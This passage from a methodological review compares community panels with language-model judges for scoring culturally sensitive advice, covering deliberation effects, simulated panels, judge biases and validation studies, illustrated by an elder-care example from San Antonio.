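Groups were less likely to resolve a case when members attributed their disagreement to personal taste, unclear definitions or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a resolution were almost 90% lower if everyone in a group called the case subjective than if nobody did. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

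When groups did agree, members often said that someone had pointed out a detail they had missed, given a helpful example or clarified the task. Discussion therefore seems better at correcting misreadings than at resolving differences in values. A San Antonio panel might quickly agree that "put her name down now" means joining a waiting list, but still disagree about whether the daughter should do it. Researchers would then know that the remaining disagreement isn't a misunderstanding.

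Schaekermann and colleagues also included two small comparison groups. People in one group saw how others had voted and could then change their own answer, but didn't discuss it. People in the other answered again without seeing the votes or having a discussion. Both groups would be worth including in a test of panels on model-written text. If San Antonio caregivers changed their scores as much in these groups as after a discussion, the discussion would have added reasons but not improved the scores.

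Such a test should also use several panels, because a single panel can't show whether another panel from the same community would have reached the same conclusion. Schaekermann and colleagues, for example, had up to 16 separate groups discuss the same ambiguous text.

### The case for considered judgment

The best-known argument for panels comes from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced information, have them discuss the issue and then survey them again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim is for people to reach a more considered judgment after hearing competing arguments and perspectives unlike their own.

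The argument applies directly to the reflective target, which is what members would endorse after thinking a text over. A caregiver who scores the care-home reply in two minutes may be reacting to the words "care home" without having considered what will happen to the mother if the daughter collapses from exhaustion. To get her considered view, researchers have to give her time to think and reasons to weigh.

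Discussion can also help people understand why they disagree, even if they don't end up agreeing. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, measures this with the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, participants rate statements about an issue and rank possible policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate two correlations, one for how similar their ratings of the statements are and one for how similar their rankings are. Then

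index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

Suppose two caregivers' ratings of statements about family duty and health have a correlation of 0.7, but their rankings of five replies to the daughter have a correlation of only 0.1. The gap is 0.6, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.5, the gap falls to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6. Two people with opposite reasons and equally opposite rankings would score 1, because their reasons explain their disagreement.

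Across 12 citizens' assemblies with 407 participants in total, the index rose by 0.099 on average. That corresponds to a fall of about 0.05 in the average gap, so even well-organised deliberation brought only a modest gain. A panel assessing model-written text could use the same measure, with replies in place of policies.

### What can go wrong in the room?

One danger is that a few people dominate the discussion. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. Their model implies that the odds of agreement were less than a quarter as high when all members wrote the same amount as when the quietest member wrote almost nothing. Domination could explain this, but so could quick persuasion, since someone who is quickly convinced has little more to write. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement as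 a sign of a good discussion.

Anonymous chat and private second scores reduce the pressure to conform, which may be especially important in a community that values deference. In San Antonio, a niece who believes in *respeto* may not want to contradict her aunt in front of others, so a panel could reproduce the hierarchy that its members disagree about. Researchers could hold separate sessions for younger and older caregivers before bringing them together.

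Another danger is group polarisation, in which people who already lean the same way push each other further. Five caregivers who each give the care-home reply 20 might all give it 5 after agreeing with one another for an hour. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research in which time limits reduced the number of arguments and polarised discussions. They also describe remedies, including diverse membership, encouragement of dissent, clear voting rules and separate groups discussing the same problem.

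Participants in the citizens' assemblies kept most of their differences, which is somewhat reassuring. The average distance between their answers fell by only about 6%, though the whole group could still have shifted in one direction. Assemblies also recruit for diversity, which a panel of friends recommended by a parish priest would lack.

The hardest objection to answer is that panel members may stop thinking like the people they represent. After spending nine months reviewing a dementia course, the San Antonio council asked for more material on hospice care. Advice that the council would approve might shock a neighbour who has never discussed hospice care.

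A defender of deliberative polling would reply that a panel is meant to estimate what the community would think if everybody had the same chance to learn and reflect, not to predict the neighbour's reaction. Five people from a caregiver support programme can't provide that estimate because they don't start out representative of the community.

Publishing the scores from before and after the discussion at least shows how far a panel has moved. Researchers could also give the panel's reasons to community members who didn't take part and have them score the texts. If their scores move in the same direction, the panel has probably found arguments that matter to the community; otherwise, its conclusions may reflect little more than what happened in that discussion. When most people will read a reply once, on a phone, the scores from before the discussion usually better predict how they will receive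 it.

### Can language models replace the panel?

Since panels are expensive, researchers have tried simulating them with language models. Jang and colleagues tested simulated panels against a real deliberative poll, South Korea's 2017 citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the participants before they received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

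For each of six language models, the researchers created 498 agents by giving copies of the model short profiles of real people who had answered the first survey. Each profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey question, read summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a comparison condition, agents produced the same number of statements but couldn't see one another's.

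The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side:

| Stage | Real panel | Six models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| After statements without seeing the others' | not applicable | 27.9% to 48.6% |

The real panel consistently favoured resuming construction, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping it. All six models correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the difference.

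The debates also made little difference. Agents that couldn't see each other's statements ended up with much the same opinions as those that could. A further test showed agents an argument against their position and varied its stated source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. Discounting what other members say undermines the main purpose of a panel. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own earlier statement, 81 to 93% switched.

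The comparison isn't entirely fair. The real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators, while the agents had very thin profiles and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. But richer profiles didn't help much in a separate test, in which 640 simulated Koreans with detailed life stories answered questions from national surveys. When the surveys showed that one demographic group favoured a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. A simulated San Antonio panel could therefore begin deliberating with the differences between older and younger caregivers' views reversed.

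Flechtner found a related problem in 1,980 simulation runs with groups of five agents, on topics from the 12 citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions scored about as well as a human deliberative poll on respect, justification and engagement (2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4). But the agents started with only about a third of the diversity of views that people had, and discussion slightly increased their differences, whereas it had reduced people's. In a small trial of 60 discussions on three topics, giving agents profiles based on the answers of real assembly members raised their initial diversity above the human level but didn't improve the Deliberative Reason Index. A polite and thoughtful transcript is therefore not enough to show that deliberation affected a simulated panel's views as it would a real panel's.

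Simulated panels may be more useful for preparing a discussion. In the Korean study, the number of distinct reasons agents gave nearly doubled over the course of a debate, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. A moderator in San Antonio could use a list of such reasons to check whether the briefing material leaves out an important argument. Jang and colleagues couldn't test how well the agents' arguments match real people's, because their surveys recorded opinions but not the reasons for them. The caregivers would therefore still need to add their own arguments.

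## How does a model judge score a text?

A model judge knows only what a researcher puts in its prompt and what it learned in training. Imagine that the daughter in San Antonio gets this short version of the shared-care advice:

> Keep your mother at home, and pay a carer to come three days a week so that you can keep your job. Ask your brothers to take the weekends. Getting help doesn't make you a bad daughter.

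Researchers can ask a judge about this reply in four main ways:

| Design | What the judge receives besides the question and the reply | What it might return |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | Criteria with a scale from 1 to 5 | 4, with a reason |
| Choice between two texts | The care-home reply and the definition of a value | "2", for the care-home reply |
| Check against a norm | "Children have a duty to look after an ill parent" | "Aligned" |
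| Predicted rating | Information about one member, such as the nurse | 4, as the nurse's likely rating |

### Rubrics and norms

A rubric might give a 5 to advice that fully respects the family's duty to care. A panel might argue at length over whether paying a carer meets that standard, but the model judge scores the advice immediately, based on whatever its training data contained about Mexican American families. If the rubric specifies that outside help is acceptable as long as the family stays in charge, the judge gets that part of the standard from the prompt, where community members can read it and object.

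A stated norm leaves the same gap. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models' answers respect human rights, has judges label each answer "aligned" or "misaligned" and rate it from 1 (fully aligned) to 9 (fully misaligned). The researchers tried brief instructions, detailed instructions and four worked examples. They excluded answers that people had marked "partially aligned" from these tests and analysed them separately. The shared-care reply could easily be marked "partially aligned", since under its plan the mother would stay at home but a stranger would provide part of her care.

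A yes-or-no check can also test for recognition. *InsideOut* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge whether AI-written interview scripts took an insider's or an outsider's view of a culture. Unless the prompt describes how insiders talk, the judge relies on its training data for that too.

### Choosing between two replies

In a pairwise choice, the judge compares two texts. For their Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a user's message, two replies and a definition based on the World Values Survey's website. According to the definition, traditional values emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, and deference to authority, while secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual autonomy. The judge must choose the reply that shows more secular-rational values and end its answer with 1 or 2. With a second prompt, it chooses the reply that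 shows more self-expression, as opposed to a concern with economic and physical security.

GPT-4o answers each question twice, with the replies in opposite orders. If the two answers conflict, the one with the higher probability is final. For example, if it chooses the care-home reply with a probability of 0.95 in one order and the shared-care reply with a probability of 0.60 in the other, the final choice is the care-home reply. Equal probabilities count as a tie.

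This judge relies mostly on the prompt's definition of "traditional", which anyone can read and dispute. But that definition describes societies in general and isn't specific to San Antonio. The judge can place the care-home reply on the secular side, but that score doesn't show whether a Mexican American family would accept the reply.

The judge was 80 to 91% accurate on labelled pairs, and did better on self-expression than on secular-rational values. These pairs were fairly easy, because the researchers had prompted a model to write replies with different values and kept sets with clear contrasts. They later used 120 pairs of replies to other questions to test a version that could also declare a tie. It scored 86% for secular-rational values and 78% for self-expression, with half marks when either the judge's verdict or the label was a tie, but not both. The researchers wrote all the labels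 themselves, so these scores measure how well the judge applies their definitions.

Asking about a named value is safer than asking which reply is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges and found that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on about 86% of judgments about particular attributes. Two judges could agree that the care-home reply favours the career and the shared-care reply favours the family, and still disagree about which is better. An overall verdict therefore depends on how the judge weighs one value against another, and the community should decide that weighting.

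Asking separate questions also lets a judge model assess style apart from values. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), a judge compared replies once for authentic tone and reasoning and once for consistency with a survey answer. Its judgments matched people's less closely on authenticity than on consistency.

### Telling the judge to answer as a member

Researchers often try to give a judge a community's perspective by assigning it a persona. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of judges under cultural ambiguity, told models that they were American or Chinese and asked them to answer with a number from 1 to 5, as a "typical" member of that nationality would. A San Antonio version might begin, "You are a Mexican American caregiver." This prompt tells the judge whom to imitate but not what such caregivers think, so the judge still relies on its training for that.

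Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested personas on 23 models that anyone can download. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of real demographic groups. They used a measure of similarity that takes the whole spread of ratings into account:

similarity = 1 − (average distance the ratings must move to match ÷ longest possible distance)

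On a scale from 1 to 5, two ratings can differ by at most 4 points. Suppose half a group rates a text 4 and half rates it 5, while the judge puts all its probability on 4. Half the group's ratings must move by one point to match the judge's, which is an average of 0.5 points per rating, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875.

Without a persona, the judges' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Personas didn't reliably correct this. Among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, a Black persona reduced similarity to Black raters on offensiveness by 0.074, as if 30% of the ratings had moved one point further away.

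The judges seem to have exaggerated how much each group's ratings differ from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black persona raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet a female persona raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. A judge told to be a Mexican American caregiver might similarly overstate the importance of family duty and mark down the shared-care reply for including a paid carer. The study can't confirm this, because its racial groups were White, Black and Asian, and none of its tasks concerned advice.

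Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily bring a model's ratings closer to people's. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five small models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, and tried every combination of the attributes in their data. Agreement with people was generally best with one to three attributes and worse with all of them. Some of that advantage may be luck, since the researchers could pick the best of many short personas but had only one with every attribute. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no persona.

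A predicted rating also depends on what the prompt asks the imagined member. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge to predict how far people would feel an answer represented them, based on the OvertonBench questions. The original prompt asked whether the whole answer would represent one user's view, and the researchers rewrote it to ask whether a user's view appeared among several. If a reply described both home care and nursing homes, the nurse's aunts might find their view included without feeling that the whole reply represented them.

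### Learning from members' ratings

Examples give the judge evidence about actual members of the community. A researcher could put the nurse's ratings of 20 other replies in the prompt, with her reasons, and ask the judge to predict her rating of the shared-care reply. If she had given high scores to replies that accept outside help, the judge could predict a high score for this one too.

Two entries in a 2025 competition on predicting people's ratings used this approach. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) gave a model a rater's demographic details, past ratings and explanations. Each prompt fit about 16 to 35 examples, depending on the task, and the researchers also trained the model on such examples. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) predicted each rater's label from that person's earlier labels, then combined the predictions into a distribution. In San Antonio, this method could predict that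 seven caregivers would accept the reply and three would reject it, instead of giving one average score.

Training changes the model itself. The judge predicts a person's rating, and the training process adjusts the model to reduce the error. After thousands of examples, the model no longer needs them in its prompt. But it may have learned more about the raters than about their community. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that adding demographic details helped trained models mainly when an unusual combination of details identified a particular rater. The models didn't learn patterns that carried over to new people. A judge trained on the nurse's ratings may therefore predict her next rating well but her neighbour's badly.

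### DeliberationJudge and the problem of five systems

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationJudge, a model trained to judge summaries of public opinion. To build it, the researchers recruited 4,500 people in the United States, 450 for each of ten questions on topics such as tipping and health insurance. Each person wrote an opinion, rated an AI-written summary of other people's opinions and compared it with a second summary.

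The researchers used 3,600 of these cases to train DeBERTa, a small language model, and kept 900 for testing. DeliberationJudge receives the question, one person's opinion and a summary. It returns four scores from 0 to 1, for representativeness (how well the summary reflects that person's opinion), informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymakers. Researchers could adapt the design to San Antonio by supplying the nurse's own statement about elder care and the chatbot's reply. The judge could then use her words as well as what it had learned from other people's ratings.

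Five language models had written the summaries. The researchers ranked these systems by people's average ratings and by DeliberationJudge's scores, and found a rank correlation of 0.60 for representativeness. The formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems. With five systems, this simplifies to 1 − (sum of squared differences) ÷ 20. If the judge put people's first choice third and their third choice first, but got the other three right, the differences would be 2 and 2. The squares add up to 8, which gives 1 − 8 ÷ 20 = 0.60.

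Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, and 21 of these give a correlation of at least 0.60, so a judge that ordered the systems at random would do this well 17.5% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with both a nearly perfect judge and one that tends to reverse the order.

The correlation over individual ratings is much more informative because it uses the whole test set. For representativeness, DeliberationJudge's correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 with five examples in its prompt. But the test may have favoured DeliberationJudge, because it could have learned in training which summaries people generally liked. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers divided the cases at random, so nearly every test summary must also have appeared in training with someone else's rating.

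In a harder test with two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the original ten questions also did worse on the new ones, falling from 0.29 to 0.16. Researchers who train a judge on elder care should therefore test it again before using it for advice on marriage or money.

### Order, length and tone

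Judges can also respond to features unrelated to values. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. A judge comparing two replies to the daughter might likewise favour the one next to her question.

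The usual control is to judge each pair of texts in both orders and count conflicting answers as a tie. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and had them consider each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%. The study didn't test whether they also brought the judges closer to people's preferences.

Averaging repeated runs doesn't correct a judge's bias toward one position, so the texts still need to be compared in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026. Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable answers, but it favored the text in one position in about 69% of comparisons. Running it ten times in the same order would only measure that bias more precisely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no order bias, so researchers need to check the model they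 use.

The order of the scores in a rubric can affect even a judge that scores one text at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) controls for this by rotating the scores so that each appears equally often in each position. For a five-point scale, that takes ten prompts per text.

The effect of length varies by task. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one still won 57%. This preference isn't always a mistake, because a longer summary can include more of the article. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict on general chatbot questions, although they used two of the same judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), longer replies won only 53.7% of comparisons. Researchers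 comparing advice can ask for replies of similar length and check whether length still predicts the winner.

A confident tone could mislead a judge in the same way. To test this, researchers could write the shared-care reply twice, once with "you should" and once with "you might consider", and compare the scores. They would also need community members' ratings of both versions, because a family that values respect for elders may have good reason to prefer the gentler one.

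### Scores bunched near the top

Judges that score one text at a time tend to give high scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score replies that another rater had already accepted or rejected. Some judges gave even the rejected replies an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. With scores so close together, ties were common. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the accepted and rejected replies the same score in about 42% of cases.

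The scores also changed between runs. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score the same reply ten times, with some randomness in its output. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time. Averaging the runs reduces this variation. Another solution is to use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score:

weighted score = sum of (each score × its probability)

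If a judge gives the shared-care reply a 50% chance of a 7, a 40% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9, the average weighted by those probabilities is 7.6. Another reply with an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8 gets 7.2. Both replies would most often receive a 7, but their weighted scores differ. This method breaks ties, but it doesn't correct a judge that scores everything too high.

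Texts with known properties can reveal that problem. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a left-leaning reply, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, so the judges could tell the replies apart but didn't place the balanced one at zero. The benchmark averages scores from judges with different political leanings to limit the influence of any one judge, though averaging can't remove a lean they all share. In San Antonio, researchers could include a few replies that caregivers have already rated as poor. If the judge gives those 7 out of 10, a 7 for the shared-care reply means very little.

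Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the scale, prompt and model for judges of sentiment and toxicity. The choice of model mattered most, but changing only the scale shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 tended to rate toxicity too high, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. More detailed prompts with examples helped with toxicity but made little difference to sentiment.

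Researchers therefore need to publish the exact model, prompt and scale along with the scores. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) lists 45 questions for documenting a judge, including whose values its criteria reflect. For a judge of elder-care advice, researchers could usefully answer that question by stating who wrote the rubric and whether any caregivers in San Antonio had approved it.

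## How closely do model judges match community members?

Even when a judge is fully documented, researchers still need to check whether its scores agree with the community's. Ochieng and colleagues did this for five African communities. They asked five model judges to score the 199 illustrated diabetes stories that community members had scored, using the same scale from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every story three times, and the researchers averaged the results. The judges saw a rubric and a list of cultural categories, such as food and forms of address, but none of the members' scores.

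The table gives the lowest and highest result among the five judges:

| Community | Members' average | Correlation with members | Judge's average minus members' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

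### Ranking and score bias

To get a feel for these correlations, imagine picking two stories at random and asking which one is better. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, then

chance that judge and members agree = ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

GPT-5.5's correlation with community members was 0.88 for the Luo stories, 0.51 for the Xichangana and 0.28 for the AmaXhosa. At those correlations, it would pick the same one of two stories as the members about 84%, 67% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

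A model judge with little score bias can still rank stories poorly, so average scores alone can be misleading. GPT-5.5's average score for the AmaXhosa stories matched the members' to the nearest point, but the model was only slightly better than chance at telling which stories they preferred. It ranked the Xichangana stories somewhat better but scored them 36 points too high.

Judges can also be too harsh. GPT-5.5 gave the Kikuyu stories about 61 points on average, while Kikuyu readers gave them about 76. A publisher that used GPT-5.5's scores with a pass mark of 65 would reject the average Kikuyu story.

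Adding each gap to the members' average gives the judge's own average. GPT-5.5 averaged between 60 and 63 for all five communities and Kimi-K2.6 between 58 and 63, while members' averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. These two judges could rank stories about the same community to some extent, but their averages did not show that the Xichangana stories had failed and the Kikuyu ones had mostly succeeded.

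Some of the gap may be due to stricter Xichangana readers, since nobody scored stories about two communities. But these readers named specific faults, such as Brazilian-sounding Portuguese, so strictness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rubrics also differed slightly. For the highest scores, members had to look for authenticity, while the judges' prompt required "full relevance to the question", meaning the diabetes question the story was supposed to answer. This could have raised the judges' scores, but the prompt was the same for every community.

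The AmaXhosa correlations are the least certain, because they rest on 40 stories and two readers, both women in their twenties. With so few stories, GPT-5.5's result of 0.28 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Disagreement between the two women doesn't explain the low result, since their average was reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.88. But they might share opinions that other AmaXhosa readers don't hold.

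No judge was best for every community. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest correlation for the Luo stories, and the larger of two Qwen models had the highest for the Hausa and Kikuyu stories. The smaller Qwen model, with nine billion parameters, ranked first for the AmaXhosa and last for the Xichangana. Validating a judge with Luo readers therefore provides little evidence of how well it will match AmaXhosa readers, even with the same stories, rubric and prompt.

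### Do judges notice the same details?

A judge can give a story the same score as members do, but for different reasons. Ochieng and colleagues tested this by having the judges quote the culturally important passages and assign each one to a category. They compared these with the passages that members had marked as fitting their community.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the judges scored 0.09 when both the passage and its category had to be identical. The score was 0.22 when the passages only had to share more than half the words of the shorter one. Part of the gap is due to length, because members tended to mark a short phrase such as "morning prayers", while judges often quoted most of a sentence. When the researchers compared only the categories, the score rose to 0.46.

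Members also differed from each other in which passages they marked, with an overlap of 0.42. The judges were much more consistent across repeated runs, with an overlap of 0.78, but they reliably picked out passages that members mostly hadn't marked.

The overlap also has little to do with how well the judges scored the stories. By the looser measure, it was highest for the Xichangana stories (0.28), where the judges' scores were furthest off, and only 0.23 for the Luo stories, where the correlations were excellent. A judge that scores accurately may therefore still give an explanation that wouldn't make sense to a member. The test also covered only details that members thought were right, so it doesn't show whether a judge would catch an error such as a dance presented as a food, which is what a developer trying to fix the stories most needs to know.

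### Fluency and cultural knowledge in Igbo

Scoring language separately from culture shows more clearly where a judge fails. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, did this for Igbo, which about 30 million people speak in southern Nigeria. They asked models open questions about Igbo life in English and in Igbo, such as what it means to a family when a kola nut breaks into five parts. One native-speaking linguist scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria:

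- Linguistic Quality covers grammar and fluency.
- Pragmatic Proficiency is how well the answer suits the context.
- Epistemic Fidelity is factual accuracy and cultural reliability.
- Representational Richness is depth and nuance.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, leaving out its own. That gave 1,238 answers from seven models with both a human and a machine score. Agreement is measured here by weighted kappa, which treats a one-point difference as less serious than a two-point difference:

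| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Same score | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Quality | 0.83 | 0.89 | 91% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic Proficiency | 0.26 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Epistemic Fidelity | 0.11 | 0.28 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational Richness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The judge was very good at recognising fluent Igbo, though many cases were easy. Some smaller models failed to write coherent Igbo, and one 167-word answer was almost entirely one word repeated.

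Pragmatic Proficiency looks like another case of good ranking with a large score bias. The judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the linguist but scored them 0.79 points higher on average, on a two-point scale. The ranking may be less impressive than it seems. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average for Pragmatic Proficiency was about half the average for Linguistic Quality, as if most fluent answers had received one point and most broken ones none. A judge that measured only fluency could then rank the answers well without being able to assess what suits an Igbo setting.

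The judge, Gemini, agreed least with the linguist on the two criteria that concern cultural knowledge. The linguist gave almost every answer 0 for Epistemic Fidelity. Such lopsided scores lower kappa, but raw agreement was also low. The linguist's average was 0.05, so at most about 5% of answers scored above 0, and a judge that gave every answer 0 would have matched the linguist about 95% of the time. Gemini matched in 60% of cases. It overrated GPT-OSS 120B the most, giving it an average of 1.11, compared with the linguist's 0.07.

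The linguist gave each answer the same score on both Epistemic Fidelity and Representational Richness, so these two failures are not independent. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer can't be rich if it is false. They also acknowledge that with one annotator they can't separate the judge's mistakes from that person's habits. A second linguist might have given partial credit more often, which would have brought the averages closer together.

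Most of the questions test knowledge of customs and beliefs, but some concern values. One proverb teaches that people should share resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A model might instead explain it as a call to give each person an equal share. A judge that didn't know the proverb could easily accept this explanation because it is clear and fluent and sounds fair.

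### Does it help to give the judge a standard?

Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered the Igbo questions itself. It was right 97% of the time when it could choose from four options, but when it had to explain the answer in its own words, the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully correct. Judges' results may be uneven because they can apply a standard someone gives them but often can't supply one themselves. Uzor and colleagues published the prompts for the answering models but not for the judge, so it is unclear whether the judge had the correct answers when it scored the others.

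*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave its model judges the standard to apply. The researchers took social norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs, and had a language model turn each norm into a situation. In a Thai example, a colleague presents a plan with several errors, and the norm is that people generally avoid criticising others directly. Two model judges saw the situation, the norm and a model's advice, and labelled the advice "aligned", "partially aligned" or "misaligned".

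Three people, given the same information as the judges, labelled a sample of the advice, producing 105 labels in total. Kappa between their labels and the judges' was 0.72 for one judge and 0.73 for the other. This is far higher than the 0.11 for Epistemic Fidelity in Igbo, but the task was also much easier. The people and the judges only had to compare a piece of advice with a sentence they were given, which someone who had never been to Thailand could do. The result shows that the judges can apply the Cultural Atlas, but not that Thai people would agree with the judges' labels.

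*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* allows a fairer test, because the same judge scored the same texts on two criteria but had a standard for only one. Models wrote replies as a typical member of some group in Singapore, such as Chinese Buddhists. The judge compared pairs of replies for consistency with the World Values Survey, using a prompt that included the group's most common answer. It also compared their fit to the persona, in tone and reasoning, using a prompt that included an instruction to avoid superficial stereotypes but no description of how such a person talks. Three Singaporeans or long-term residents also compared 100 pairs on both criteria.

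| Criterion | Kappa, judge with people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the survey answer | 0.631 | 0.605 |
| Fit to the persona | 0.318 | 0.388 |

The judge's agreement with people was 0.313 lower on the persona than on the survey answer. People's agreement with each other also fell, by 0.217, so about two-thirds of the drop appears even without a model judge. Fit to a persona is harder to agree on, which makes the judge's drop weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. The judge agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other on the survey answer (by 0.03) and slightly less on the persona (by 0.07), but with 100 pairs these differences could be due to chance. The annotators also didn't necessarily belong to the groups they were judging, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't show that a Chinese Buddhist, for example, would recognise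 the persona.

The annotators later read the judge's reasoning and rated how much they agreed with it. For fit to the persona, they gave it 3.45 out of 5 on average, although they had independently chosen the same winner as the judge only 47% of the time. Researchers should therefore collect people's judgments before showing them the model's, because a plausible argument can make a judge look more accurate than it is.

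The explanation also doesn't fit every result. Nobody told the African study's judges what Luo readers expect of a story, yet they ranked the Luo stories very well. The Igbo judge recognised good Igbo, presumably because it had learned the language in training. A judge may not need a written standard if it already knows enough about what it is judging. But a researcher can't tell from a judge's answers whether it does. When the judges marked passages, their answers were as repeatable for the AmaXhosa stories as for the Luo ones.

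Giving the judge a standard has a risk of its own. Arif and colleagues also told three models a false norm, for instance that people in Thailand generally do criticise others directly, and asked for advice. The percentages show how often the judges found the advice aligned with the documented norm:

| Model | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 93% | 18% |
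| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 93% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 75% | 96% | 43% |

The models often followed a false norm in the prompt even though they could give an aligned answer without it. When the researchers blocked Llama from attending to the false norm while it wrote, aligned answers rose from 18% to 58% on a sample of situations, about the same as with no stated norm.

These three models are all fairly small, and they were giving advice rather than judging it. But if judges behave the same way, they will follow a mistaken rubric as closely as a correct one. Suppose a researcher writes "Mexican American families do not accept outside help" into a San Antonio rubric. A judge could then mark down the shared-care reply even if it had learned in training that many such families hire carers. Anyone else using the rubric would probably give similar scores, so high agreement wouldn't expose the error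 unless caregivers also scored the replies without the rubric.

A better experiment would have the same judge score the same replies with no standard, with a standard written by caregivers, and with a deliberately false standard. Caregivers who hadn't seen either standard would also score the replies. If the caregiver-written standard brought the judge's scores closer to these caregivers' scores, researchers would know that it helped. The false standard would show how far a bad standard can move the judge's scores away from the caregivers'.

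### A judge that has seen the person's other ratings

Researchers can also give a judge information about individual people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this for OvertonBench, the test of how many views an answer represents. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each participant would feel represented by an answer. The prompt contained the participant's written opinion and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. They tested the judge only on the 15 political questions.

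They compared it with two simple methods that don't use a judge. One averages the participant's ratings of the other seven answers and rounds the result. The other finds the most similar of those seven answers and copies its rating.

| Method | Average error, in points | Rank correlation with actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of the other seven ratings | 0.70 | 0.64 |
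| Rating of the most similar answer | 0.72 | 0.59 |

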